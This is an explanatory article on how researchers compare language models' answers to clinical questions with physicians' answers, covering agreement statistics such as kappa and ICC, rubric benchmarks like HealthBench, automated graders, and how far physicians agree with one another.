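# How Well Language Models' Answers to Clinical Questions Match Physicians' Answers

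## What is compared when a model is tested against physicians

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are chatbots that run on such programs, and "model" here covers both the program and the chatbot. People ask models health questions, such as what a rash might be, whether two drugs are safe together or whether a pain can wait until Monday. Physicians ask them about their patients. Hundreds of studies now compare models' answers with physicians' answers, and the results range from near-complete agreement to almost none. The results vary partly because researchers differ in the questions they ask, the answer they treat as correct and what they count as a match.

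### Who asks, and with which products

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% reported taking health questions to a chatbot for at least one of eight reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% two years before. Among people who use AI for health information, 84% use ChatGPT and 49% use Gemini, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*.

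OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a small group of early users on 7 January 2026. Users could connect their medical records and wellness apps so that answers could draw on their own test results. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and reported that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the weekly figure had passed 300 million by 23 July, when the company opened a revised version to adults across the United States. These are OpenAI's own counts, and because "wellness" is a broad term, they presumably include people asking about exercise plans as well as chest pain.

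According to the July announcement, people with access to ChatGPT Health, ChatGPT's dedicated space for health, still had more than 70% of their health conversations in ordinary ChatGPT. A test of ChatGPT Health, such as an early one of its advice on urgency, therefore examines a product that handles only a minority of these users' health conversations.

The share of physicians who use AI depends heavily on what counts as use. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, 81% used AI in their work (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). That figure includes a good deal of paperwork, such as billing codes and discharge instructions. About 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and only 17% used it to help with a diagnosis.

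A study of OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, gives a better view of the clinical questions. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published it in *JAMA* in October 2026. Monthly users of the platform rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. These users include nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The 952,008 clinicians in the study, of whom 556,200 were physicians, sent about 271 million questions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence.

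According to the Miami Herald, OpenEvidence's competitors include Doximity, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, and a chatbot version of UpToDate, the reference work that many doctors already used.

### How a model produces an answer

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. People then rate sample answers or pick the better of two, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. For health questions, some of these people are physicians. OpenAI reported that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' outputs over 600,000 times, and that this feedback had influenced, for example, how urgently the models encourage someone to see a clinician. Physicians who later grade these models are therefore grading answers that other physicians helped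 shape.

To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many current models write out reasoning before the answer, and some products search the medical literature first. They still draw each word this way, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

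In an invented case, a 58-year-old man who has had gout in his big toe wakes with a hot, swollen, very painful knee but no fever. Over many runs, a model names gout 60% of the time, an infected joint 30% of the time and an injury 10% of the time. The chance that two runs give the same diagnosis is then 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%. A physician who answers "gout" will agree with the model on 60% of runs. Researchers who put the case to the model only once will record either a match or a miss, and they can't tell from that result how often the model would give a different answer.

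A product's name does not identify the model that answered. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, people on ChatGPT's free plan had GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying users could choose the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers therefore need the version and date to compare one "ChatGPT" result with another.

### Kinds of clinical question

Clinical questions differ in what a complete answer looks like, and this affects how easily anyone can score one. The examples below are invented.

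| Kind of question | Example | What the answer looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question | A woman of 45 has gained weight and has dry skin and constipation. Which of these five blood tests comes first? | One letter |
| Diagnosis from a case | A man of 70 has had a headache at one temple for two weeks, and his jaw hurts when he chews. What could explain it? | A ranked list of conditions, known as a differential diagnosis |
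| Choice of treatment | A patient with diabetes takes one blood-pressure drug and still measures 150/95. Which drug should come next? | A drug or a plan, often with more than one acceptable option |
| Urgency (triage) | My calf has been swollen and sore since yesterday's flight. Do I go to the emergency department, see a doctor this week or wait? | A level of care |
| A physician's question about evidence | Does aspirin on top of a blood thinner help a patient with stable heart disease? | A summary of studies, with sources |
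| A patient's question | My ferritin is 9. What does that mean? | An explanation in plain language |

Multiple-choice exam questions are the easiest to score because examiners have already set the correct choice, but these questions no longer distinguish the best models from one another. In September 2026, a model from OpenEvidence answered every question correctly on MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

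Scores vary more between tools when the answers are free text. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* summarises a study in *Nature Medicine* that tested five tools on several kinds of question. On questions from the US licensing exam, they finished within 9 percentage points of one another, with Gemini first at 97.4% and UpToDate last at 88.4%. On open-ended medical conversations, the gap between first and last was almost 27 points. GPT led with 88.0%, and OpenEvidence scored 62.6%, down from 89.6% on the exam. The exam score is the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, while the conversation score gives credit for points on a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. A model can lose rubric points by leaving out something true, so OpenEvidence's 27-point drop cannot be read as an equal loss of medical knowledge.

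Researchers also test models on different questions from the ones people mostly ask. In the *JAMA* study, according to Harvard Medical School, only 13.9% of clinicians' queries concerned diagnosis, whereas about a third of physicians' questions concerned treatment and management. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that evaluations of these tools rest largely on hypothetical or exam-style questions. For their own evaluation, they used 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had sent to OpenEvidence.

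The public's questions are also different. Kikuchi and colleagues found that in the Pew survey 25% of adults used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. People write these questions themselves and may leave out the most important fact. A vignette, the short written case that many studies use as a test question, usually includes it.

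### The answer that counts as correct

To score a model's answer, researchers need a reference answer to compare it with, and their choice of reference can determine the result. The reference can come from one physician, a panel of physicians, a published guideline or the diagnosis that later tests confirm.

For the man with the swollen knee, the model might answer, "This is a gout flare. Take an anti-inflammatory drug and rest the leg."

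A family doctor reads the same case and writes much the same thing, so the model's answer counts as a match with this one physician's. Five specialists then consider the case. Two say gout, but three say that nobody can rule out an infected joint without testing fluid from the knee, and that an infection can ruin the joint within days. The panel's consensus is to take a fluid sample the same day, so the model's answer is a miss by that standard. It also misses under the guideline in this example, which says doctors should treat any hot, swollen joint as infected until a fluid sample shows otherwise. The laboratory then finds gout crystals and no bacteria in the fluid, so the model's answer is right when compared with the confirmed diagnosis.

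This one answer has scored two matches and two misses. If the laboratory had found bacteria, it would have scored one match and three misses, even though the model's answer, the doctor's answer, the panel's judgment and the guideline would all have been the same. Comparison with the confirmed diagnosis tests whether the model guessed the disease correctly, while comparison with the panel and the guideline tests whether its plan was safe given what anyone could know that morning.

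A reference answer from one physician is easy to obtain, but it reflects that physician's habits, and a colleague might have answered differently. A panel's answer evens out individual habits but tends to hide disagreement, so a model gets no credit for agreeing with two specialists out of five. Guidelines usually rest on a review of trials, which gives them more authority than any one doctor's opinion, but they describe typical patients and can differ between countries. Their publishers also revise them, so a model that learned from older text may repeat advice that used to be correct.

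A confirmed diagnosis is the most accurate standard for judging an answer, but many clinical questions have no equivalent. A biopsy can show whether a lump was cancer, but no laboratory test can show which blood-pressure drug a patient should have had next, or whether an explanation of a ferritin result was a good one. Even diagnoses can be confirmed only for patients whom doctors investigated thoroughly, and those patients are unlikely to be typical of everyone who asks.

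### Four questions about one answer

Studies, and even more so news reports about them, often conflate four questions: whether the model's answer matches physicians' answers, whether it is correct, whether physicians like it, and whether the person who asked ends up better off.

Agreement with physicians differs most clearly from accuracy when physicians make mistakes. Suppose each case has a single right answer, and physicians find it in 80% of cases. A model that was always right would then agree with them in only 80% of cases. If the model is right in 90%, its agreement with physicians can be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on whether they make the same errors on the same cases. Agreement reaches 90% only if every error the model makes repeats one of the physicians' errors, so higher agreement is not a better result here. An agreement figure alone, even one corrected for chance, such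 as the statistic kappa, does not show who was right where the two differed.

Many studies measure a third thing, approval, by having physicians grade the answers for qualities such as correctness, clarity and completeness. These grades are opinions, and a fluent, thorough-looking answer may get a higher grade than it deserves, particularly when the grader has no confirmed diagnosis to check it against. The family doctor might approve of the gout answer even if it alarmed the three specialists. Patients also rate answers highly. Kikuchi and colleagues report that 95% of Americans who use chatbots for health call the information at least somewhat helpful. In an earlier poll, from February and March 2026, KFF (2026) found that 92% of those who had asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the responses, though only 19% were very satisfied. Most of these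 people had no independent way to tell whether an answer was correct.

Whether the user ends up better off depends on what happens after the answer. If the man with the swollen knee reads "gout" and sees a doctor that afternoon anyway, a wrong answer does him little harm. If the joint is infected and he rests it for a week instead, he may lose the use of it. In the same KFF poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

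Physicians are better able to catch an error, but less so outside their own field. In the *JAMA* study, between 35% and 88% of physicians' questions fell outside their field, depending on the specialty. Patel and colleagues recorded who asked each question and what it was about, but as Nonalgorithmic points out, their data cannot show whether the answers were right or whether care improved.

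## How agreement is measured

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same judgment. The raters can be a physician and a model answering the same question, two physicians judging a model's answers, or a physician and an automated grader (a model that scores another model's answers). Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it can be high just because both raters give one verdict, such as "correct," in nearly every case.

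### Two raters and a yes-or-no verdict

Suppose two physicians each mark 100 of a model's answers as acceptable or unacceptable. They both accept 85 answers and both reject 1, so they agree on 86. Each also accepts 7 that the other rejects, which means each accepts 92 in total. Two people who accepted 92% of answers at random, without reading them, would both accept 84.6% (0.92 × 0.92) and both reject 0.6% (0.08 × 0.08), so they would agree 85.3% of the time. The physicians' agreement is less than one percentage point higher than that.

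Cohen's kappa puts that gain on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When observed agreement is 86% and chance agreement is 85.3%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.05. If the physicians instead both accept 43 answers and both reject 43, again with 7 disagreements each way, observed agreement is still 86%. But each physician now accepts half the answers, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.72.

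The kappa of 0.05 reflects a real disagreement about which answers are bad. Each physician rejected eight answers, and only one answer is on both lists, so a hospital that wanted to find the bad answers would get a different list from each physician. However, when one verdict is rare, a few answers can change kappa a lot. If both physicians had rejected two of the answers they both accepted, percent agreement would still be 86%, but kappa would rise to 0.22.

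Some researchers therefore add a version of kappa that ignores how common each verdict is. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, calculate it as twice the observed agreement minus 1. It is 0.72 for both sets of physicians because it only rescales percent agreement, which is the same for both.

Researchers often use macro-F1 when one rater's verdicts serve as the reference. For each verdict, they calculate an F1 score, 2a / (2a + d), where a is the number of answers to which both raters gave that verdict and d is the number on which they disagreed. Macro-F1 is the average of the two verdicts' scores. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, uses it because the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. When both physicians reject only one answer, F1 is 0.92 for "acceptable"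 and 0.13 for "unacceptable", and macro-F1 is 0.52.

| Measure | Both accept 85, both reject 1 | Both accept 43, both reject 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Kappa ignoring how common each verdict is | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's o1-preview which tests it would order next in published cases. Two physicians scored each plan 2 if it nearly matched what the patient's doctors had done, 1 if it would have helped and 0 if it would not. They gave the same score in 113 of 132 cases (86%), but kappa was only 0.28. Brodeur and colleagues attributed the low kappa to imbalance in the scores, since 87.5% of the plans ended up with a 2 and 1.5% with a 0. Two physicians also scored the model's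 diagnoses. Those scores were more spread out, and kappa was 0.66 even though the physicians agreed on slightly fewer cases (84%).

Kappa is usually weighted when scores have an order. With linear weights, a disagreement of two points counts twice as much as a disagreement of one, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much. Weighting can make kappa look better than percent agreement. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) trained a grader that gave exactly the physicians' score on only 61% of answers to one set of cases, yet quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.80, presumably because most misses were small on the 19-point rubric.

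Many papers describe kappa values with words, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. These bands are a convention and are not based on how much disagreement is safe in a given clinical task.

### Several raters, and scores on a scale

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a panel. For each answer, researchers calculate the share of rater pairs that agree. They then average this share over all the answers and correct for chance with the same formula. A panel of twelve physicians has 66 pairs. If seven physicians approve an answer and five don't, 21 pairs agree on approval and 10 on disapproval. Only 31 of the 66 pairs (47%) therefore agree, even though a majority of the panel approves the answer.

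Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated even when some ratings are missing, and researchers can choose how heavily each kind of disagreement counts. Philipp and colleagues used it to measure agreement among a panel of ten physicians. Alpha was 0.60 for whether an answer was correct, but only 0.21 for whether the question was easy, medium or hard. For the difficulty ratings, a disagreement between "easy" and "hard" counted four times as much as one between adjacent levels.

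Many studies that score answers report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than differences between raters or random error. Suppose one physician gives five answers 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and a harsher colleague gives the same answers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Percent agreement is zero if only identical scores count as a match, but 100% if scores within two points do. The ordinary correlation is 1, because the colleague's scores are always exactly two points lower. The ICC for absolute agreement is 0.56, because it counts the colleague's harshness as disagreement.

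Looser definitions of a match are common. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a study of case reports written by models, used the two-point rule and found that a grader and clinicians agreed on factual accuracy in 23 of 30 assessments. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, reports that graders and clinicians came within one point of each other 79% to 93% of the time. On a five-point scale, two people scoring at random would come that close 52% of the time.

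The ICC has a weakness similar to kappa's. If all the answers are about equally good, the ICC falls even when raters give close scores, because there is little real variation to detect. If every rating is identical, the ICC is undefined. It is therefore most useful next to a human comparison. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that MedHELM researchers found an ICC of 0.47 between a panel of graders and clinicians, which would seem poor without the comparison figure of 0.43 among the clinicians themselves.

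### An early study that found little agreement

Dash, Thapa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, found that GPT-4 agreed with the reference answer on only a fifth of physicians' questions. The model is long out of date, but the study shows how much such a figure depends on how agreement is counted. The questions came from a consultation service at Stanford. Between February 2017 and August 2019, clinicians sent the service questions for which good evidence was lacking. Its staff searched the hospital's records for similar patients, analysed what happened to them and wrote a report. The researchers kept 66 of 154 questions, dropping duplicates, questions about Stanford's own patient numbers, questions that didn't clearly define the patients and treatments, and questions without a separate report.

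In March 2023, researchers put 66 questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a line or two of instruction, such as "Act as an AI doctor". Twelve physicians then read each question, the conclusion of a report on it, and both models' answers. For each answer, they chose "Agree", "Disagree" or "Unable to assess" in response to a statement that it was similar to the report and "would lead me to the same action". They also judged whether any part of the answer was wrong enough to harm a patient. A verdict counted only if at least seven of the twelve physicians gave it.

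| Majority verdict | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the report | 8 | 13 |
| Disagrees with the report | 20 | 15 |
| Unable to assess | 9 | 3 |
| No majority | 29 | 35 |

GPT-4's 13 matches are 20% of all 66 questions and 46% of the 28 questions on which a majority either agreed or disagreed. For GPT-3.5, the figures are 12% and 29%. In the 20% figure, the 35 questions on which the physicians reached no verdict count against GPT-4. The 46% figure excludes those questions, which may well have been harder to answer. The abstract's figure, "less than 20%", doesn't show that the most common result was no verdict.

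Agreement among the physicians was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.14 for whether the answer matched the report and 0.09 for whether it could do harm. No answer from either model seemed harmful to a majority, but 22 seemed harmful to at least one physician. Nine of GPT-4's answers contained partly or wholly invented references, which not every physician regarded as harmful. Dash and colleagues deliberately set no rules for resolving such differences, because a clinician reading a model's answer at work has none either. The statement about matching also combined two questions, since an answer can differ from a report and still lead a physician to the same action. Raters may have handled such cases differently.

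The reference answers limit the finding even more. Each came from one hospital's records, which the models had never seen. A model that answered from the published literature was compared with what had happened to a particular group of patients in one part of California. Some groups were too small for the report to answer the question, so a majority of physicians sometimes chose "Unable to assess". Analyses of past records can also mislead, for instance when doctors gave a drug mainly to sicker patients. Dash and colleagues caution that disagreement with a report doesn't make a model's answer useless, and that agreement may be falsely reassuring. Clinicians turned to the service when good evidence was lacking, so a model trained on published text had little relevant evidence to use.

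### Scoring free text with a rubric

When twelve physicians each read 132 answers, they do 1,584 readings to cover only 66 questions. Researchers who want to test many models on thousands of questions need a method that takes less of physicians' time.

Some measures compare an answer's wording with that of a reference answer. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, so synonyms can count. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* that these measures capture similarity of wording, not medical correctness. For example, if the reference answer is "Do not take ibuprofen with this blood thinner," the answer "Take ibuprofen with this blood thinner" repeats six of its eight words but gives the opposite advice. A correct answer such as "Avoid anti-inflammatory drugs while on warfarin" shares no words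 with the reference. Requiring identical wording would also miss many correct answers. On 3,040 questions, none of the five models Philipp and colleagues tested reproduced the reference answer word for word, yet physicians judged 59% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to those questions correct.

Scoring against a rubric avoids the problem of wording. The best-known example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and physicians wrote criteria for judging the reply. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with positive points for something desirable and negative points for something wrong or dangerous. In two examples quoted in *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a reply gains 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and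 loses 8 if it "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose."

The model under test writes a reply, and an automated grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checks it against the criteria one at a time. The score for the conversation is the sum of the points for all criteria met, divided by the most points a reply could earn. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) describes the last step, which is to average the scores over all the conversations and raise the average to 0 if it is negative or lower it to 1 if it is above 1.

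Suppose someone asks what to do about a missed warfarin tablet. An invented rubric for this question gives 7 points for warning against a double dose, 5 for suggesting a call to the clinic, 4 for asking when the tablet was due and 4 for describing the signs of a blood clot. It subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose. The score is the total divided by the maximum of 20. A reply that only gives the warning and suggests the call earns 12 points and scores 0.60. A dangerous reply that recommends a double dose, but also suggests the call, asks when the tablet was due and describes the signs of a clot, earns 13 points and loses 8, so it still has a positive score of 0.25.

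A HealthBench score of 0.60 means that a model earned 60% of the available points, not that 60% of its answers were right or that physicians agreed with 60% of them. Each scoring criterion belongs to one of five categories (accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, quality of communication and following instructions), so researchers can report a separate score for each category.

Longer answers have more chances to earn points on a rubric. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers and scored them with their own rubric. Scores rose by about 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every 1,000 extra characters. Some of that gain must come from useful content, so it isn't obvious how to correct for length. HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 cases based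 on clinicians' questions, adjusts its score for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

Rubrics also reflect the assumptions of the health system in which physicians wrote them. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan, changing details such as emergency numbers, available drugs and blood-pressure categories. They then graded the same replies with the adapted criteria and with a plain translation. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when they only reran the grader. Under the translated criteria, a model could lose points for advice that is correct in Japan, though the ranking of the 18 models stayed much the same.

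### How OpenAI checked its grader against physicians

All this depends on GPT-4.1 judging the criteria as a physician would. To test this, OpenAI had physicians grade some of the same replies. Borgohain and Mariathas describe the resulting data as 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 reply-criterion pairs, usually with two physicians per pair. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a random sample of 3,000 and got 0.707. In the same comparison, physicians reached 0.681 with one another.

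Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of cases. A grader that marked every criterion as met would match 77% of their verdicts but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.44. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 is well above 0.44 but well below 1. These results support OpenAI's claim that the grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. They do not show that the grader is right, because physicians themselves disagree about ambiguous criteria, how much risk to accept, and other matters.

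The published check of GPT-4.1's grading covered only 34 criteria, all of which HealthBench reuses across many conversations, such as one about referring emergencies. It did not directly test how well GPT-4.1 grades criteria written for a single conversation, which make up most of the rubric and 85% of the 41,180 criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used.

### Automated graders in 2026

Automated graders are now common in medical research. Li and colleagues found 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026 that used them. In 13 of these, percent agreement between graders and experts ranged from 66% to 96%. Ten reported kappa, from 0.59 to 0.88, and 13 reported a correlation, from 0.40 to 0.94. Graders tended to do well on narrow tasks with clear criteria and worse on judgments such as the quality of counselling. Agreement also depended heavily on the human standard used. One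 grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

Philipp and colleagues compared language models with physicians as graders. They had five models answer 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Ten physicians marked the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. All ten graded answers to the same 200 questions, and at least two graded answers to each of the others. Nine models then graded the same answers by the same criteria.

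For the 200 shared questions, the researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.709. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten, and the weakest, a small model called Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.327. A majority is easier to agree with than a single physician because it smooths out individual quirks, and pairs of physicians averaged only 0.612. Comparing Gemini's 0.694 with that figure would have made the grader seem better than the physicians.

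The study also found two faults that a single agreement figure would not reveal. Four of the five graders that had also written answers marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than graders from other model families did. Most graders also almost never abstained. Seven of the nine declined to judge about 0.5% of answers or fewer overall, and Gemini 3 Flash never abstained, while the typical physician declined to judge 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The questions were short and factual, and the graders could see the reference answer, so agreement on longer clinical advice could be lower.

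Buckley and colleagues studied longer answers. They collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given in seven published studies, and had current models score the same answers using the same rubrics. On three of five tasks, the best commercial model agreed with physicians at least as often as physicians agreed with one another. On the other two it agreed less often, at 87% compared with 92% among physicians for difficult diagnostic cases, and 84% compared with 95% for questions about managing patients. No model was reliable throughout. For identical answers to one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average score of 74%, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57%.

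Buckley and colleagues found no consistent tendency for these three models to favour their own answers, so the bias in the German study may depend on the model or the task. They also trained a smaller model further on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 points on all five tasks and reached the physicians' own level on three. However, a grader trained this way learns the preferences of a particular panel, including any bad habits.

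Agreement probably also depends on how precisely physicians write the criteria. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, physicians split each expected answer into small points that a grader could check separately, and tied the medical points to a passage in a guideline or textbook. On 1,296 verdicts, the grader reached a macro-F1 of 0.930 against the majority of three physicians, while individual physicians averaged 0.904 against a reference based on the others. Both figures are far above those for HealthBench. Agreement was lowest for both the grader and the physicians on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient. All the replies came from one model, so these results may not hold for other models. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models both write and apply the rubrics for 92 questions about lung cancer, and reported 90% agreement with clinicians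 and a kappa of 0.77.

Overall agreement can be high even when agreement on the most important criterion is poor. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three graders voted on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The kappa between their vote and the human consensus was 0.74 overall, but it ranged by criterion from 0.34 for whether the reply embellished what the user had said to 0.97 for whether it failed to refer the user to help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five graders in which even the best reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends checking graders against physicians on each criterion separately.

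Some graders are also too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four graders with two clinicians on 50 replies. GPT-5.5, one of the graders, passed 17 replies that the stricter clinician failed. Requiring all four graders to approve a reply roughly halved these errors. But the kappa between the two clinicians was only 0.47, so the number of errors depends on which clinician is the reference. In *PatientAgentBench*, by contrast, the graders were mostly a little harsher than the clinicians.

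In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of graders matched the original expert panels' scores more closely than a second panel of physicians did. The comparison is rough because the second panel rescored only 30 cases, while the graders scored 300. Still, it suggests that replacing a grader with a few physicians may not always give a more dependable score.

### Errors that a rubric doesn't mention

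Even a perfect grader can check only what the rubric covers. In the warfarin example, a reply could give the warning, suggest the call, ask when the tablet was due and then give a usual dose ten times too high. It would score 0.80, because no criterion covers the usual dose.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, and a second model then planted a single error in each answer, leaving the rest unchanged. The 13 kinds of error included a wrong dose, a missed reason not to give a drug, and advice to wait when the patient needed care. To check whether the errors mattered, 12 reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, looked at 117 pairs of answers, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of these reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or the treatment.

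The researchers then scored both versions with each benchmark's own rubric and grader. The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie. They counted 1 when the original scored higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 when the version with the error scored higher, then took the average. A rubric that always detected the error would get 1, and one that never detected it would get 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599, the highest of the three. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with eleven for HealthBench, got close to 0.5.

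Rubrics caught errors best when a criterion named the fact that the error had changed. They often caught wrong treatments and advice to wait too long, errors that physicians tend to anticipate. Wrong doses and thresholds, such as an incorrect blood-pressure target, were among the errors they caught least often, although the reviewers strongly agreed that these could change a patient's care. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high barely changed the score. Ties were also the most common result on HealthBench with two other graders, which suggests that the main problem is what the rubrics cover.

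Because the errors were planted, the study doesn't show how often models make such mistakes on their own. It does show that a high rubric score is weak evidence that an answer contains no dangerous mistake. Farrow and colleagues tried one remedy on 380 HealthBench pairs that had tied. They had a model break each answer into separate claims and search the web for evidence on each one. This caught more than three-quarters of the planted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody had checked whether those claims were wrong.

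## How far physicians agree with one another

A model's agreement with physicians is hard to interpret without knowing how well physicians agree with one another, which varies with the task and the pair of physicians. In the studies that Buckley and colleagues reanalysed, two physicians nearly always agreed when scoring answers about managing patients, but for one set of diagnostic cases the gap between their scores was within a tenth of the maximum score only 67% of the time. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, one clinician agreed with the study's author on 47 of 50 verdicts, a kappa of 0.88, but the kappa between that clinician and a second one was the 0.47 already mentioned.

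### Specialists reading the same slide

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 US pathologists each read 60 slides from a set of 240 and classify each slide as benign, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), or invasive cancer. Three internationally known specialists had already read all 240 slides separately, then met to agree on a reference diagnosis for each.

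| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists who matched it | Specialists' own first readings that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |
| All slides | 75% | 90% |

Before they met, all three specialists agreed on only 75% of the slides. No later test result confirmed their consensus diagnoses either. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's categories predict patients' outcomes any better than the other pathologists' do.

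The 75% match understates everyday agreement, because the researchers deliberately included many slides with atypia and DCIS. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* gives an estimate of 92.3% for the usual mix of biopsies. Agreement is lower for women diagnosed with atypia, more than half of whom would get a less serious diagnosis from a panel.

Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier readings. For *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), Jackson and colleagues had pathologists read 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the two readings agreed only 53% of the time on atypia. Consistency can be much higher when the task is narrow and the readers have trained for it. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists judged whether a tumour's score for one protein passed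 a fixed cutoff. Their second reading matched their first 96% of the time for a cutoff of 1% and 91% of the time for a cutoff of 50%. They did both readings during one training course, so some may have remembered the samples.

Psychiatrists have no specimen to examine, and their agreement varies widely by diagnosis. Borgohain and Mariathas cite trials of the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, in which kappa was between 0.60 and 0.79 for some diagnoses but only 0.28 for major depression, even though clinicians used written criteria.

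### Why physicians split over the same reply

OpenAI collected 60,896 physician verdicts on models' replies to check its HealthBench grader. They are the largest body of evidence on how far physicians agree when judging a reply, which is a different task from making a diagnosis. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians, usually two to a case, disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They agreed on the other 77.5%, but chance alone would produce 65% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.36.

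Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the sources of the differences by counting "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then dividing up the variance, which measures how widely the verdicts spread around their average.

| Source of variance | Share | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others across the board |
| The criterion | 15.8% | Replies meet some criteria more often than others |
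| Everything else | 81.8% | The particular reply, and how a particular physician judges it |

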